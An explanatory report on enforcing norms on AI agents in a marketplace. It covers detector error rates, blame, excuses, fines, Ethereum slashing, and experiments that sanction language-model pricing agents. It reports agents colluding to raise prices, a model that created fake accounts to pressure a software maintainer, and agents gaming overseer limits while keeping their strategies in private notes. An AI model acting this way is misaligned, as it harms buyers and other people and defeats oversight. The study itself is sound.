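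The figures in this example are realistic. In the test by Shang and colleagues, half of the runs contained a violation, a far higher share than would occur in the marketplace. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to their detectors' error rates in a system where 2% of actions are violations.

| Detector | Violations flagged | Compliant actions flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are violations |
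|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 66.2% | 2.4% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 96.8% | 5.3% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.4% | 9.2% | 17% |
| GPT-6-luna | 86.2% | 15.3% | 10% |

PolicyGuard-4B would have the highest share of correct flags, although it misses a third of the violations. The best detector therefore depends on what happens after a flag. Wrong flags matter most if a flag leads straight to a fine, while missed violations matter more if it only leads to a closer look.

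A second check can remove most of the wrong flags. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates examines only the 67 flagged listings, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It confirms about 16 of the 18 false listings and only two or three of the 49 honest ones. About 87% of the confirmed flags are then correct, and the marketplace still catches 81% of all false listings.

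The assumption that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes is strong, because an unusual but honest phrase that misleads one language model may well mislead another. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's wrong flags, about 24 honest listings remain flagged, and only 40% of the confirmed flags are correct. Running the same model twice with the same instructions could leave the share of correct flags close to 27%.

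So the second check should use different evidence. Having a person examine the actual jackets behind the 67 flags takes about 17 hours a day, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. That person's mistakes will also have little to do with how the listing was worded.

Complaints also provide evidence different from the detector's. If 40 of every 100 listings that buyers complain about are false, the original detector flags 36 of the false listings and three honest ones, so 92% of its flags are correct. This is another reason to judge only the cases that somebody raises, as long as most complaints are honest.

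However, more checks do not always help. If the marketplace acts whenever either of two independent detectors flags a listing, it catches almost all the false listings, but it also flags about 96 honest ones, and only 17% of its flags are right. Checking every step of an agent's work causes a similar problem. If mistakes are independent and 5% of honest actions are wrongly flagged, an honest agent that takes 20 actions a day has a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag on any given day.

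### Tracing a violation to an agent

Once the marketplace detects a false listing, it can usually identify the account that published it. But Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith note that the agent that breaks a norm may not be the guilty one, and they list assigning blame among the field's open problems. For example, a seller may have called a jacket waterproof because its supplier's agent gave it a false description.

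Good records settle some of these cases. If the supplier sent the description in a message that the marketplace can read, the seller can use it as evidence. The ledgers of Nagarajan and colleagues failed in some cases because they did not record who had taken each action. Logging which agent took an action is much easier than working it out later.

Other cases require a judgement about causes. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Who&When from records of failed tasks in 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

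The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the exact step was right in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The tests used models that are now well over a year old, so current models may do much better, but fines could not be based on a method that picks the wrong agent almost half the time.

The definition is also limited as a basis for punishment. Suppose one of a seller's agents researches the jacket, a second writes the listing and a third checks it. The first wrongly reports that the jacket is waterproof, the second repeats this, and the third fails to notice. The definition assigns the failure to the first agent because it made the earliest decisive error. But the third agent's only job was to catch such errors, so a seller who wants to repair the system should probably look at both the first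 and the third.

The marketplace can avoid this question by holding each operator responsible for everything its agents do. It then only has to trace a violation to an operator's account, and the operator can work out which of its agents to fix. This doesn't settle violations that involve more than one operator, such as the supplier's false description. In those cases, the marketplace can fine the seller and let the seller recover the money from the supplier, if their contract allows this.

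### Harm that several agents cause together

Responsibility for collusion is harder to assign, because the harm may not depend on any one agent. Suppose seven sellers all keep their jacket prices high, and buyers overpay whenever at least four of them do. Without any one seller's high prices, buyers would still have overpaid, because the other six kept theirs high. The obvious test, which holds a seller responsible only if the harm would not have occurred without them, therefore finds nobody responsible.

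In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a measure that avoids this result. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other agents that would have had to act differently for that agent's own choice to become decisive. In the example, three other sellers would have had to lower their prices to leave exactly four with high prices, so each seller has a degree of 1/4. If only four sellers had colluded, each would have a degree of 1.

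The measure matches the intuition that responsibility can be shared, but it would be a poor way to set fines. The seven degrees add up to 1.75, so they do not divide the harm into shares. Each seller's degree also falls as more sellers join, so a seller could reduce its fine by recruiting others.

It is more practical to write the norm about each agent's own conduct. The marketplace can forbid sellers to exchange messages about future prices, and then only has to find the messages. But sellers can also arrive at high prices without messages, by watching each other. The simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues therefore relied on patterns in public data, but these can have innocent causes. If the price of waterproof fabric rises, every seller may raise its prices in the same week. Two agents that run on the same language model may also react alike without coordinating.

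A monitor for collusion therefore needs data on several agents at once, and ideally on their costs. The judge in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* reads the recent actions of one agent at a time, so it would be unlikely to recognise collusion from a pattern in prices. When the marketplace finds such a pattern, it could investigate, compare the sellers with others that faced the same costs, and impose fines only if the pattern persists and costs cannot explain it.

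### Excuses, exceptions and protest

Even when the marketplace has established what happened and who did it, the agent may have had a good reason. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) use a three-phase description of accountability: the agent gives its account, the other side questions it, and then comes a judgement and perhaps a sanction. This lets the agent point out circumstances beyond its control, which it cannot do if the detector has only the norms and a list of actions.

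Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four kinds of intentional violation, which adds to the design work. They describe how a system could tell these apart by checking whether the agent announced the violation, what reason it gave, and whether it accepts the sanction. They also distinguish three kinds of reason. An agent gives an excuse when it argues that it could not help violating the norm, a justification when it argues that violating it was right in this case, and an explanation when it argues that the norm itself is wrong.

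| Kind of violation | How the system recognises it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | The agent gives an excuse that stands up to checking | Usually a milder sanction, and clearer information for agents |
| Direct violation | None of the other descriptions fits | Sanction, and a check on whether monitoring needs improving |
| Justified exception | The agent gives a justification that stands up and that the system accepts for this norm | Record the violation, but waive or reduce the sanction |
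| Civil disobedience | The agent violates the norm openly, calls this a protest against it, and accepts the sanction | Sanction, and a record of the protest |
| Trolling | The agent announces the violation, gives no reason, and boasts or provokes in order to be punished | Sanction, without counting the case as a reason to change the norm |

In one example of civil disobedience, a social media platform bans explicit images, and activists post pictures that explain how to check for breast cancer. They post them openly, knowing that the platform will ban them, because they want it to change the rule. A user who posted the same pictures secretly would count as a direct violator.

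The system first works out which norms applied and which the agent broke. If information is missing or contradictory, it tries to complete the record. It then checks any justification before sorting the remaining cases. A waiver does not erase the violation or change the norm, so the marketplace can still count how often sellers needed an exception. Direct violation is the default, so the agent must show that it had a good reason.

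Unintentional violations may be common among language-model agents that work for different departments or companies. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in 200 simulated workflows in which each agent knew only its own department's rules. An engineering agent, for example, did not know the personnel department's rules about salary data. Violations were concentrated where data passed between departments. A fine would do little to prevent such violations, but telling the receiving agent about the rule might prevent many of them.

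Slavkovik and colleagues leave open when a justification should count. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) designed agents that apply three criteria before they break a rule. The violation must be necessary to avoid real harm, it must be no larger than needed, and there must be no permitted action that would achieve the same result. In their simulated town, a pedestrian escaping from a fire may cross on red but may not take somebody's bicycle. How strong the case must be also depends on the agent's character.

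The marketplace could apply the same three criteria after a violation. Suppose a seller ships a different jacket from the one listed because the original turned out to contain a toxic dye. Sending the toxic jacket would have harmed the buyer, but the seller could have cancelled the order, so the exception fails the third criterion. The simulated pedestrians each had their own threshold, but sellers should share one, since otherwise bold sellers would get away with more violations than cautious ones.

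False reasons are a more serious problem. Slavkovik and colleagues require a reason, at a minimum, to be relevant, to fit the agent's own account of events, and not to conflict with reliable evidence. A language model can easily write a story that meets all three conditions, especially when little reliable evidence exists. For example, a seller could claim that its supplier said by telephone that the jacket was waterproof. The marketplace would do better to require positive evidence, such as a certificate that it can check with the laboratory. A false claim of protest is less of a problem, because the protester still pays the fine.

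The architecture is entirely conceptual. Slavkovik and colleagues decided against building a small test system because they thought it would teach them little more than analysis did. They also assume that the institution never makes mistakes, and leave appeals for future work. That assumption doesn't hold for the detector in the base-rate example, which makes 49 mistakes a day. A seller whose jacket really is waterproof can only deny the violation, and a denial is not an excuse, justification or protest. The system classes that seller as a direct violator unless somebody corrects the record.

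## Choosing a sanction and setting its size

Once the marketplace has found a false listing, traced it to a seller and rejected the seller's excuse, it can warn or fine the seller, lower its rating, limit how much it may list, or remove it. Which sanction the marketplace chooses, and how it sets the size, depend on whether it wants to make cheating unprofitable or to keep a particular seller away from buyers.

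### The kinds of sanction

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) classifies sanctions by six features. Purpose is probably the most useful of these to a designer. Punishment imposes a loss to discourage further violations. Incapacitation temporarily restricts what an agent can do, and blocking does so permanently. Guidance tells the agent how to comply. Reward and enablement respond to good behaviour, for instance by letting a reliable seller list more products.

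The other features describe who issues the sanction (a recognised authority or other participants), whom it reaches, whether it works directly or through other agents' later choices, whether it is a penalty or a reward, and whether the target notices it. Nardin and colleagues illustrate them with an electricity market. After a power cut, a regulator can fine the energy company 1% to 5% of its monthly profit, or suspend a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. If neighbours lose money because a household neglects its solar panels, the neighbours can suggest regular servicing, ask for compensation, or warn others about the household.

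The table applies the scheme to the marketplace.

| Sanction | Main purpose | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Guidance | Somebody who reads it and can change the agent |
| Fine | Punishment | Money that the marketplace can reach |
| Lower reputation | Punishment through buyers' choices | Buyers who act on ratings, and an identity that the seller cannot easily replace |
| Rate limit | Partial incapacitation | Control over access, and a limit on accounts per operator |
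| Suspension | Temporary incapacitation | The same, plus a test for readmission |
| Removal | Permanent incapacitation | A way to recognise the seller if it returns |
| Penalty on the operator | Punishment | A known operator within reach of the marketplace or a court |

Fornara and Colombetti separate sanctions that the violator has to carry out from those that an enforcer may apply. A fine belongs to the first group, so the system must also check that the violator pays it. An enforcer can lower an agent's reputation or expel the agent without its cooperation. A marketplace that holds a seller's deposit can also collect a fine without the seller's cooperation.

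A sanction cannot deter a seller that does not notice it. If the marketplace moves a dishonest seller's listings to the bottom of the search results without telling the seller, buyers are safer, but the seller may attribute its falling sales to an unrelated cause.

### When a fine is large enough

The economist Gary Becker analysed punishment as part of the price of an offence. In *Crime and Punishment*, which he first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from their alternatives. If the offence brings an income Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to a fine f, the expected benefit is

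p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U measures how much the offender values each amount of money. For an offender that cares only about its average income, this simplifies to Y − p × f. If a violation earns g more than honest behaviour, it stops paying when

p × f ≥ g.

To deter cheating, the expected fine has to be at least as large as the gain. Suppose a marketplace audits a quarter of its listings, chosen at random, and an audit catches 90% of the false ones. A false listing then has a 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 chance of a fine. If it would gain 40 credits, the fine has to be at least 40 / 0.225, or about 178 credits.

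That figure is slightly too low, because honest sellers sometimes pay fines as well. If an audit wrongly flags 5% of honest listings, an honest listing has a 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 chance of a fine. A seller that cheats gives up an option that already carried some risk, so only the difference between the two chances deters it. The condition becomes

(chance of a fine if guilty − chance of a fine if innocent) × f ≥ g.

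The difference here is 0.2125, so the fine has to be about 188 credits. The survey article *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) gives the same condition with the two kinds of error written separately. It multiplies the chance of detection by one minus the sum of the share of guilty people whom the court acquits and the share of innocent people whom it convicts.

In this formula, missing a violation and punishing an honest agent weaken deterrence equally, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) point out. An audit that catches 80% of false listings and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones needs a fine of 213 credits, and so does an audit that catches 90% and wrongly flags 15%. But honest sellers pay three times as much in wrongful fines under the second audit.

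Lando rejects the correction for cases where a court punishes the wrong person, and only partly accepts it when the court misjudges what the defendant did. If somebody decides not to rob a bank, there is no robbery to investigate, so no court can wrongly convict them of it. They may still be convicted of another person's crime, but robbing the bank would not remove that risk.

The marketplace's random audits are of the second kind, because they examine honest listings and misjudge some of them. If the marketplace instead fined sellers for listings that someone else had published, honest and dishonest sellers would face about the same risk, and 178 credits would still be enough.

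Both versions of the condition require the marketplace to know what a seller gains. For a gain of 400 credits, the fine would have to be about 1,882. Polinsky and Shavell instead set the fine by dividing the harm by the chance of detection and adding the cost of imposing the fine, so that an offender goes ahead only if its gain exceeds the total cost to others.

Basing the fine on harm suits norms that agents sometimes have good reason to break. Suppose a late parcel causes 10 credits of harm, the courier's scans reveal every delay, and each case costs 5 credits to handle. The fine is then 10 + 5 = 15 credits. A seller that would have to spend 30 credits to ship on time pays the fine and ships late, which is cheaper overall. For false claims, which the marketplace wants to stop altogether, the seller's gain is a better starting point for the fine.

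### What the fine costs honest sellers

An honest seller is wrongly fined for 1.25% of its listings, so a fine of 188 credits costs it an average of 0.0125 × 188 = 2.35 credits per listing. If honest listings earn only 2 credits each, the fines will drive honest sellers out of the market. Polinsky and Shavell also note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities.

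If 20 of the 1,000 daily listings are false, the marketplace fines sellers for four or five false listings a day and 12 honest ones. If the fine then deters every dishonest seller, all the remaining fines fall on honest sellers. The share of fines that are correct is therefore lowest when deterrence works best, and the marketplace shouldn't take a steady flow of fines as evidence that sellers are still cheating.

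Auditing fewer listings does not reduce the average burden. Fewer honest sellers pay, but the fine has to rise in proportion. If an audit catches a share r of false listings and wrongly flags a share c of honest ones, the cost per honest listing is

g × c / (r − c),

and the number of audits does not appear in it. What helps is reducing wrong flags. With a second, independent check of every flag, the audit catches 81% of false listings and wrongly flags 0.25% of honest ones. The necessary fine rises to 198 credits, but the cost to honest sellers falls from 2.35 to 0.12 credits per listing.

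*Better that X% guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* supports this priority by extending Polinsky and Shavell's model. The paper finds that when punishing people is costly, and courts convict the guilty more often than the innocent, minimising wrongful convictions is always efficient, but some avoidable acquittals of guilty people may be worth accepting.

### Why the largest fine is not always best

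Becker noticed that a large fine can replace many inspections. If offenders respond only to the average penalty, a government can save money by catching very few of them and fining those few heavily. The table shows this trade-off for the marketplace, assuming each audit takes 15 minutes. In theory, the policies in all the rows are equally good at deterring an offence that gains 40 credits.

| Listings audited | Audit hours a day | Fine needed (credits) | Honest listings per wrongful fine |
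|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 4,706 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 25 | 471 | 200 |
| 25% | 62.5 | 188 | 80 |
| 50% | 125 | 94 | 40 |
| 100% | 250 | 47 | 20 |

The first row would save 60 hours a day compared with the third, but an honest seller could lose 4,706 credits because of one mistaken audit. A large company can treat this as an ordinary cost, while a small seller may go bankrupt. Polinsky and Shavell show that if people dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the maximum.

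Many sellers also couldn't pay a fine of 4,706 credits. If the marketplace audits a quarter of its listings, a seller with only 100 credits faces an expected fine of about 21 credits for cheating, however large the announced fine is. To deter this seller from cheating for a gain of 40 credits, the marketplace would have to audit 47% of its listings.

Very large fines also leave little room to punish worse violations more severely. Suppose one seller gains 60 credits from calling a leaky jacket waterproof, so the 188-credit fine does not deter it. Forging a test certificate would earn it another 5 credits. If the fine is the same with or without the forgery, the seller forges the certificate. An extra fine of 50 credits for forgery would cost it about 11 credits on average, so it would still make the false claim but would not forge the certificate. Economists call deterring the worse violation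 in this way marginal deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell point out that it can conflict with deterring violations altogether, because the fine for the lesser violation has to stay below the maximum. The marketplace can also deter forgery by checking certificates more often than other claims.

Offenders may also respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Becker cites studies of seven kinds of serious crime in the United States in which a higher chance of conviction usually reduced crime more than an equal percentage increase in punishment. In his model, this means the offenders like taking risks. Companies that run selling agents may behave differently, but the fine in the first row would do little to deter an operator that ignores a one-in-a-hundred risk.

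### Graduated sanctions

The marketplace can start with a mild sanction and increase it with each violation, instead of choosing one fine. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) presents such a scheme for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Sanctions escalate from warnings to rate limits, then suspended privileges, and finally a ban. They escalate slowly for poor content and faster for coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system.

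Repeated flags help distinguish dishonest sellers from unlucky ones. Suppose each seller posts one listing a day, and the marketplace suspends a seller at its third flag within 30 days. With the audits described above, the chance of suspension is 98% for a seller whose listings are all false and 0.6% for an honest seller. But an honest seller that always uses a phrase the audit misreads may collect three flags as quickly as a dishonest one, so a person should review the case before the suspension.

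Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons for punishing repeat offenders more severely, both of which apply only if the ordinary sanction deters too little. A first offence costs more if it raises the fine for the next one, and a record of offences suggests that somebody is harder to deter. But if the marketplace takes no money until the third flag, a dishonest seller publishes an average of 13 false listings before then and gains 533 credits. The marketplace could avoid this by adding an ordinary fine for each confirmed violation to the ladder, and using the warnings for cases that look like accidents.

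Johnson treats broken agents separately from malicious ones. If an agent submits duplicates or makes random formatting errors, the system puts its contributions in a low-priority queue and reduces its voting weight, but does not move it up the ladder of sanctions. This quarantine has a time limit, after which an agent that nobody has repaired faces the normal sanctions. Systematic bias, however, counts as a sign of bad intent. The design seems sensible, but Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never used the sanctions, so it provides no evidence that they work.

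It also helps to set a lower fine for sellers that report their own violations. An operator that discovers a false listing and keeps quiet faces an average fine of about 42 credits (0.225 × 188). If the marketplace charges slightly less than that for a reported violation, reporting is cheaper than keeping quiet. Polinsky and Shavell find that this barely reduces deterrence, saves investigation costs and can limit the harm, since somebody can act sooner.

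Some suspensions and bans are meant to protect buyers. According to Polinsky and Shavell, it makes sense to keep an offender out as long as the harm this prevents exceeds the cost of exclusion. The length of such a suspension or ban therefore does not depend on the chance of catching the seller. People tend to commit fewer crimes as they get older, but an unchanged program may go on publishing false claims indefinitely. The marketplace should therefore readmit an agent when its operator has shown that the fault is fixed, rather than automatically after 30 days.

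### Lasting identity, something to lose, and memory

A seller that can open a new account for free can escape most of these sanctions, because the new account has no flags, bad reviews or unpaid fines. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that participants can still cooperate if they treat newcomers badly until the newcomers have earned trust. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement in their model does much better. An entry fee would let others trust newcomers from the start, but it would keep out participants who have little to gain from joining.

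AI agents can create new identities without being asked to. In a July 2026 test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. A marketplace that counts flags or complaints by account would treat such an agent as several independent participants.

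Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues mention a proposal to give agents lasting cryptographic identities that nobody can forge. These would prove that two messages came from the same identity, but not that two identities belonged to different operators. The marketplace would also have to verify who the operator is, or make each new account expensive.

A deposit makes new accounts expensive and provides money for fines. Its size depends on how many violations a seller can commit before the marketplace reacts. With a deposit of 188 credits and no limit on listings, a seller could post 100 false listings in an hour, gain 4,000 credits and abandon the deposit. If new sellers can post only five listings a day and audits take a day, a deposit of 941 credits covers the fines even if the audits catch all five. The marketplace must also keep the deposit until it has finished the audits, or a dishonest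 seller will withdraw it first. However, honest newcomers also have to tie up 941 credits before they can sell anything.

Smaller, earlier fines can also help with sellers that have little money. Suppose one in 100 untested batches of medicine causes 5,000 credits of harm. The marketplace could fine the seller 5,000 credits when a batch causes harm, or 50 credits for each skipped test. If it detects every case, the average penalty per skipped test is the same, but far more sellers can pay 50 credits. Polinsky and Shavell give this as an advantage of punishing dangerous acts instead of their results.

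A software agent usually owns only what its operator puts in its account, so an operator could limit how much it could lose to fines by keeping the balance low. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining the principal (here the operator) for at least the part that the agent cannot pay. If both can pay, it matters little whom the marketplace fines, because the two can divide the fine by contract.

The effect of a sanction can also depend on the agent's memory. Johnson points out that many agents retain nothing between sessions, so an agent may not know it was sanctioned in the previous round. A rate limit or suspension still contains the damage because the system enforces it even if the agent does not remember it. For a fine or warning to change behaviour, somebody has to put the notice into the agent's instructions or send it to the operator. Johnson's design notifies the operator at higher levels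 of the ladder, and also lets agents and operators look up their current status. An agent that reads the notice still may not respond to it.

Operators also have to know how likely a fine is. Polinsky and Shavell note that people respond to the probability they perceive and may take time to notice an increase in enforcement. If the marketplace doubles its audits without telling anyone, it pays for the extra audits immediately but may wait months for the deterrent effect.

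### Ethereum's deposits

Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by many independently operated computers, already punishes software by taking deposits made by its operators. Its validators are programs that propose new blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks belong in the ledger. Each validator's operator deposits at least 32 ETH, the network's currency. The documentation page *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* describes different consequences for inactivity and dishonesty. A validator that fails to propose a block only misses the reward, and one that misses certain votes loses as much as it would have earned. A validator that contradicts itself loses part of its deposit and is removed from the network. This penalty is called slashing.

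Three acts lead to slashing: proposing two different blocks for the same time slot, casting two different votes with the same target, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier or later one. The designers had to define these acts exactly. Each vote links a source checkpoint to a target checkpoint, and eth2book's *Part 3* reproduces the test that compares two votes. If the first runs from source s₁ to target t₁ and the second from s₂ to t₂, the first surrounds the second when

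s₁ < s₂ and t₂ < t₁.

For example, a vote from checkpoint 3 to 8 surrounds a vote from 4 to 7. The test does not depend on intent, and the evidence is two votes from the same validator. Wrongful findings are therefore very unlikely, but a validator run by mistake on two computers at once looks the same as a dishonest one.

The immediate penalty is small. Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification of a recent upgrade, sets it at 1/4,096 of the validator's stake. That is about 0.0078 ETH for a stake of 32 ETH and 0.5 ETH for the maximum stake of 2,048 ETH. According to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, the penalty on 32 ETH had risen from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 1 ETH. At the 1 ETH rate, a validator with 2,048 ETH would have lost 64 ETH immediately.

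The validator then takes 36 days to leave. *Beyond the Basics*, by Figment, a company that runs validators, estimates that the validator loses about another 0.05 ETH during this time for the votes it cannot cast. An isolated offence therefore costs about 0.058 ETH, or 0.2% of a 32 ETH deposit.

On day 18, each slashed validator receives a further penalty that depends on how many others committed offences at around the same time. The share of its deposit that it loses is three times the offenders' share of the total stake. If validators with 5% of the stake are slashed, each loses 15% of its deposit, and if validators with a third of the stake are slashed, each loses its whole deposit. This sanction is graduated by the number of offenders instead of one offender's history. This makes sense because one validator that contradicts itself can do little damage and has probably made a mistake, while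 an attack on the ledger needs many validators acting together.

Slashing is rare. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* counts 414 cases among about 1,174,000 validators by February 2024, or 0.035%. As far as Consensys knows, operating errors caused all of them. In September 2025, 39 validators lost part of their deposits in one incident, which the news site AMBCrypto also attributes to operator error. Some operators had moved their validators to a new provider and left duplicates running. Even after this incident, the total since 2020 was below 500.

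These figures are only weak evidence that deposits deter dishonesty. Most operators run standard software that follows the rules, and an isolated violation would earn them little or nothing, so violations might be almost as rare without the penalty. Nearly all known punishments fell on careless operators rather than attackers, which is a good reason to keep the penalty for isolated offences low.

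Ethereum applies the same punishment whichever of the three rules a validator breaks. Polkadot, another public ledger, grades its penalties by the seriousness of the offence. Its *Offenses and Slashes* gives a range from 0.01% to 100% of the deposit, and the network can also disable a validator or lower its reputation.

With slashing, Ethereum's designers didn't have to control every operator's computer, but they still had to specify the violations in advance. The marketplace could also require a deposit, but it has no similar test for whether a jacket leaks. Ethereum's designers did save some work when they added a rule. As eth2book's *Part 2* explains, they had already built slashing for one part of the voting system and could easily extend it to the part that chooses between competing versions of the ledger.

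## Testing whether AI agents respond to sanctions

A fine of 188 credits deters a seller that weighs its expected gain against its expected loss. Researchers have to test whether a language model does the same. In 2026, several research groups threatened or imposed sanctions on language-model agents in simulated markets, offices and towns. The results differ widely. Severe collusion fell from half of all runs to one in eighteen in one market, but in one town a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending.

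### What a fair test needs

Suppose the marketplace wants to find out whether fines would reduce false product claims. It could run four copies of itself with the same products and seller agents:

1. No norm forbids false claims. This copy shows how often the agents make them anyway. If they hardly ever do, a fine has nothing to reduce.
2. The sellers receive the norm, but nothing happens to those that break it.
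3. The sellers also receive a notice whenever an audit finds a false claim, but they pay nothing.
4. The sellers receive the notice and pay a fine.

Comparing each copy with the one before it separates the effects of the rule, the feedback and the money. Without the third copy, the marketplace might set up deposits and fines when free notices would have worked as well.

The marketplace also has to count false claims without relying on its detector. Suppose sellers post 20 false listings a day and the detector flags 18. After the fines begin, sellers write "rain-ready" instead of "waterproof", and the detector flags only six. Flags have fallen by two thirds, but buyers receive as many leaky jackets as before. People should therefore examine jackets from a random sample of orders in every copy of the marketplace.

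Each copy also needs several runs, because the same rules can lead to very different outcomes. Ng and Shen ran each mechanism in their market simulation only once. The POLIS study compared prompts with guards but imposed no fines.

### Fines in a market with two firms

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues included the first, second and fourth conditions in their simulated Cournot market. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and the price of a product falls as the firms make more of it. The firms cannot send each other messages, but they see the results of the last 30 rounds and keep their own notes. The researchers prompt the models to maximise long-run profit.

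The firms can earn more if each stops making the product that costs it more. In the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, on which this one is modelled, the price of each product is $100 minus half the number of units on sale. One firm can make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If the firms compete on both products, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price settles at about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at $70 and earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more. Buyers then get fewer units and pay more for each.

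In the first condition, nothing forbade this. In the second, fixed text in the prompt prohibited coordination, market division and restricting output, and mentioned that somebody might monitor production. In the third, a program enforced the norms, using fixed thresholds to look for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, firms' quantities staying close together for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.

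A firm that set off the detector first received a warning without a fine. If the pattern continued, the firm paid 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension, which barred the firm from producing anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Two consecutive rounds of improvement earned a credit that the firm could use to lower its fine by one step.

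The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against itself and against the other two, which gave six pairings and 90 runs per condition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated the collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They based the rating on how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome.

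| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average rating, all pairings | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average rating, GPT-5 Mini against itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average rating, Grok-4 Fast against itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average rating, Gemini 2.5 Flash against itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

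Enforcement lowered the rating in all six pairings. The prohibition made little difference on average, although Grok's results improved greatly and GPT-5 Mini's got worse.

This is strong evidence that the whole package works in this market, but much weaker evidence that the fines were responsible. Under enforcement, the firms also received a notice every round with their status, the penalties they had paid and advice on how to recover, including "Diversify across commodities". A model that followed this advice would have stopped dividing the market even without fines. Under the written prohibition, the firms received no such feedback and were even told to set the quantities that maximised their own profit, the aim that leads them to divide the market. A condition with notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines added.

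The outcome measure is also too similar to the detector, because both rely on specialisation and market dominance. Suppose each firm made 30 units of each product. With Lin and colleagues' numbers, the price would be $70, as high as when the firms divide the market completely, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than under competition. The detector might notice that the quantities were identical, but the outcome rating would be 0. Prices would be a better measure of the harm to buyers. In their main results, Lin and colleagues report profits instead, which fell by 16%, partly because of the fines.

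High prices alone don't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how firms would react to one another. If two firms both charge a high price, a researcher has to test whether one would punish the other for charging less.

Finally, deterrence was far from complete. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it sanctioned at least one firm in 81 runs. Yet the fines seem large enough to deter firms. The lowest rate would take $630 from a firm earning $1,800, so dividing the market would stop being profitable once a firm expected a fine in more than about 56% of rounds. At the highest rate, that threshold would fall to 20%. The firms may have needed a few fines to learn this, they may never have made the calculation, or the detector may have fined innocent behaviour. Counting the fines in each round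 would help distinguish these explanations, because learning should make fines rarer as a run goes on.

### Other experiments with pricing agents

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested penalties in a market where two firms running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices instead of quantities. Garra used two prompts, both with the goal of long-run profit. The first included a warning against undermining profitability, and the second included a note that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Without regulation, 76% of runs with the first prompt ended with prices above the competitive level, compared with 29% with the second.

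A written warning lowered prices but did not bring them all down to the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the firms' profits brought prices under the first prompt close to that level. This supports the Cournot result using prices, which directly affect buyers. But adding a third seller that set its prices at random lowered prices more than the damages did, so punishment was not the most effective remedy.

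Written prohibitions also worked poorly in other experiments. In those behind *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude even after their prompts told them not to. Bojja and E (2026), in *Learning to Behave*, put two Gemini 2.5 agents in a market where one firm moves first, and found that stating norms had little effect. Adding enforcement with some probability of detection moved behaviour in the right direction. But only about 13% of behaviour was predatory without governance, so there was little for enforcement to improve.

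In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez studied overseers instead of fines. Their overseer either logged the prices of two competing agents, asked an agent once to revise its price, or vetoed the price. The best method depended on the model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and the request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three methods.

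The agents' notes suggest why. DeepSeek treated the overseer's limit as a target to overshoot, GPT-5.4 mini priced just under it, and Claude wrote about the lower price as if it had found that price in the market. An overseer that read only the agents' public explanations could miss these strategies, because some agents kept them in their private notes, and even the private notes did not always reveal them.

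### Sanctions in a simulated town

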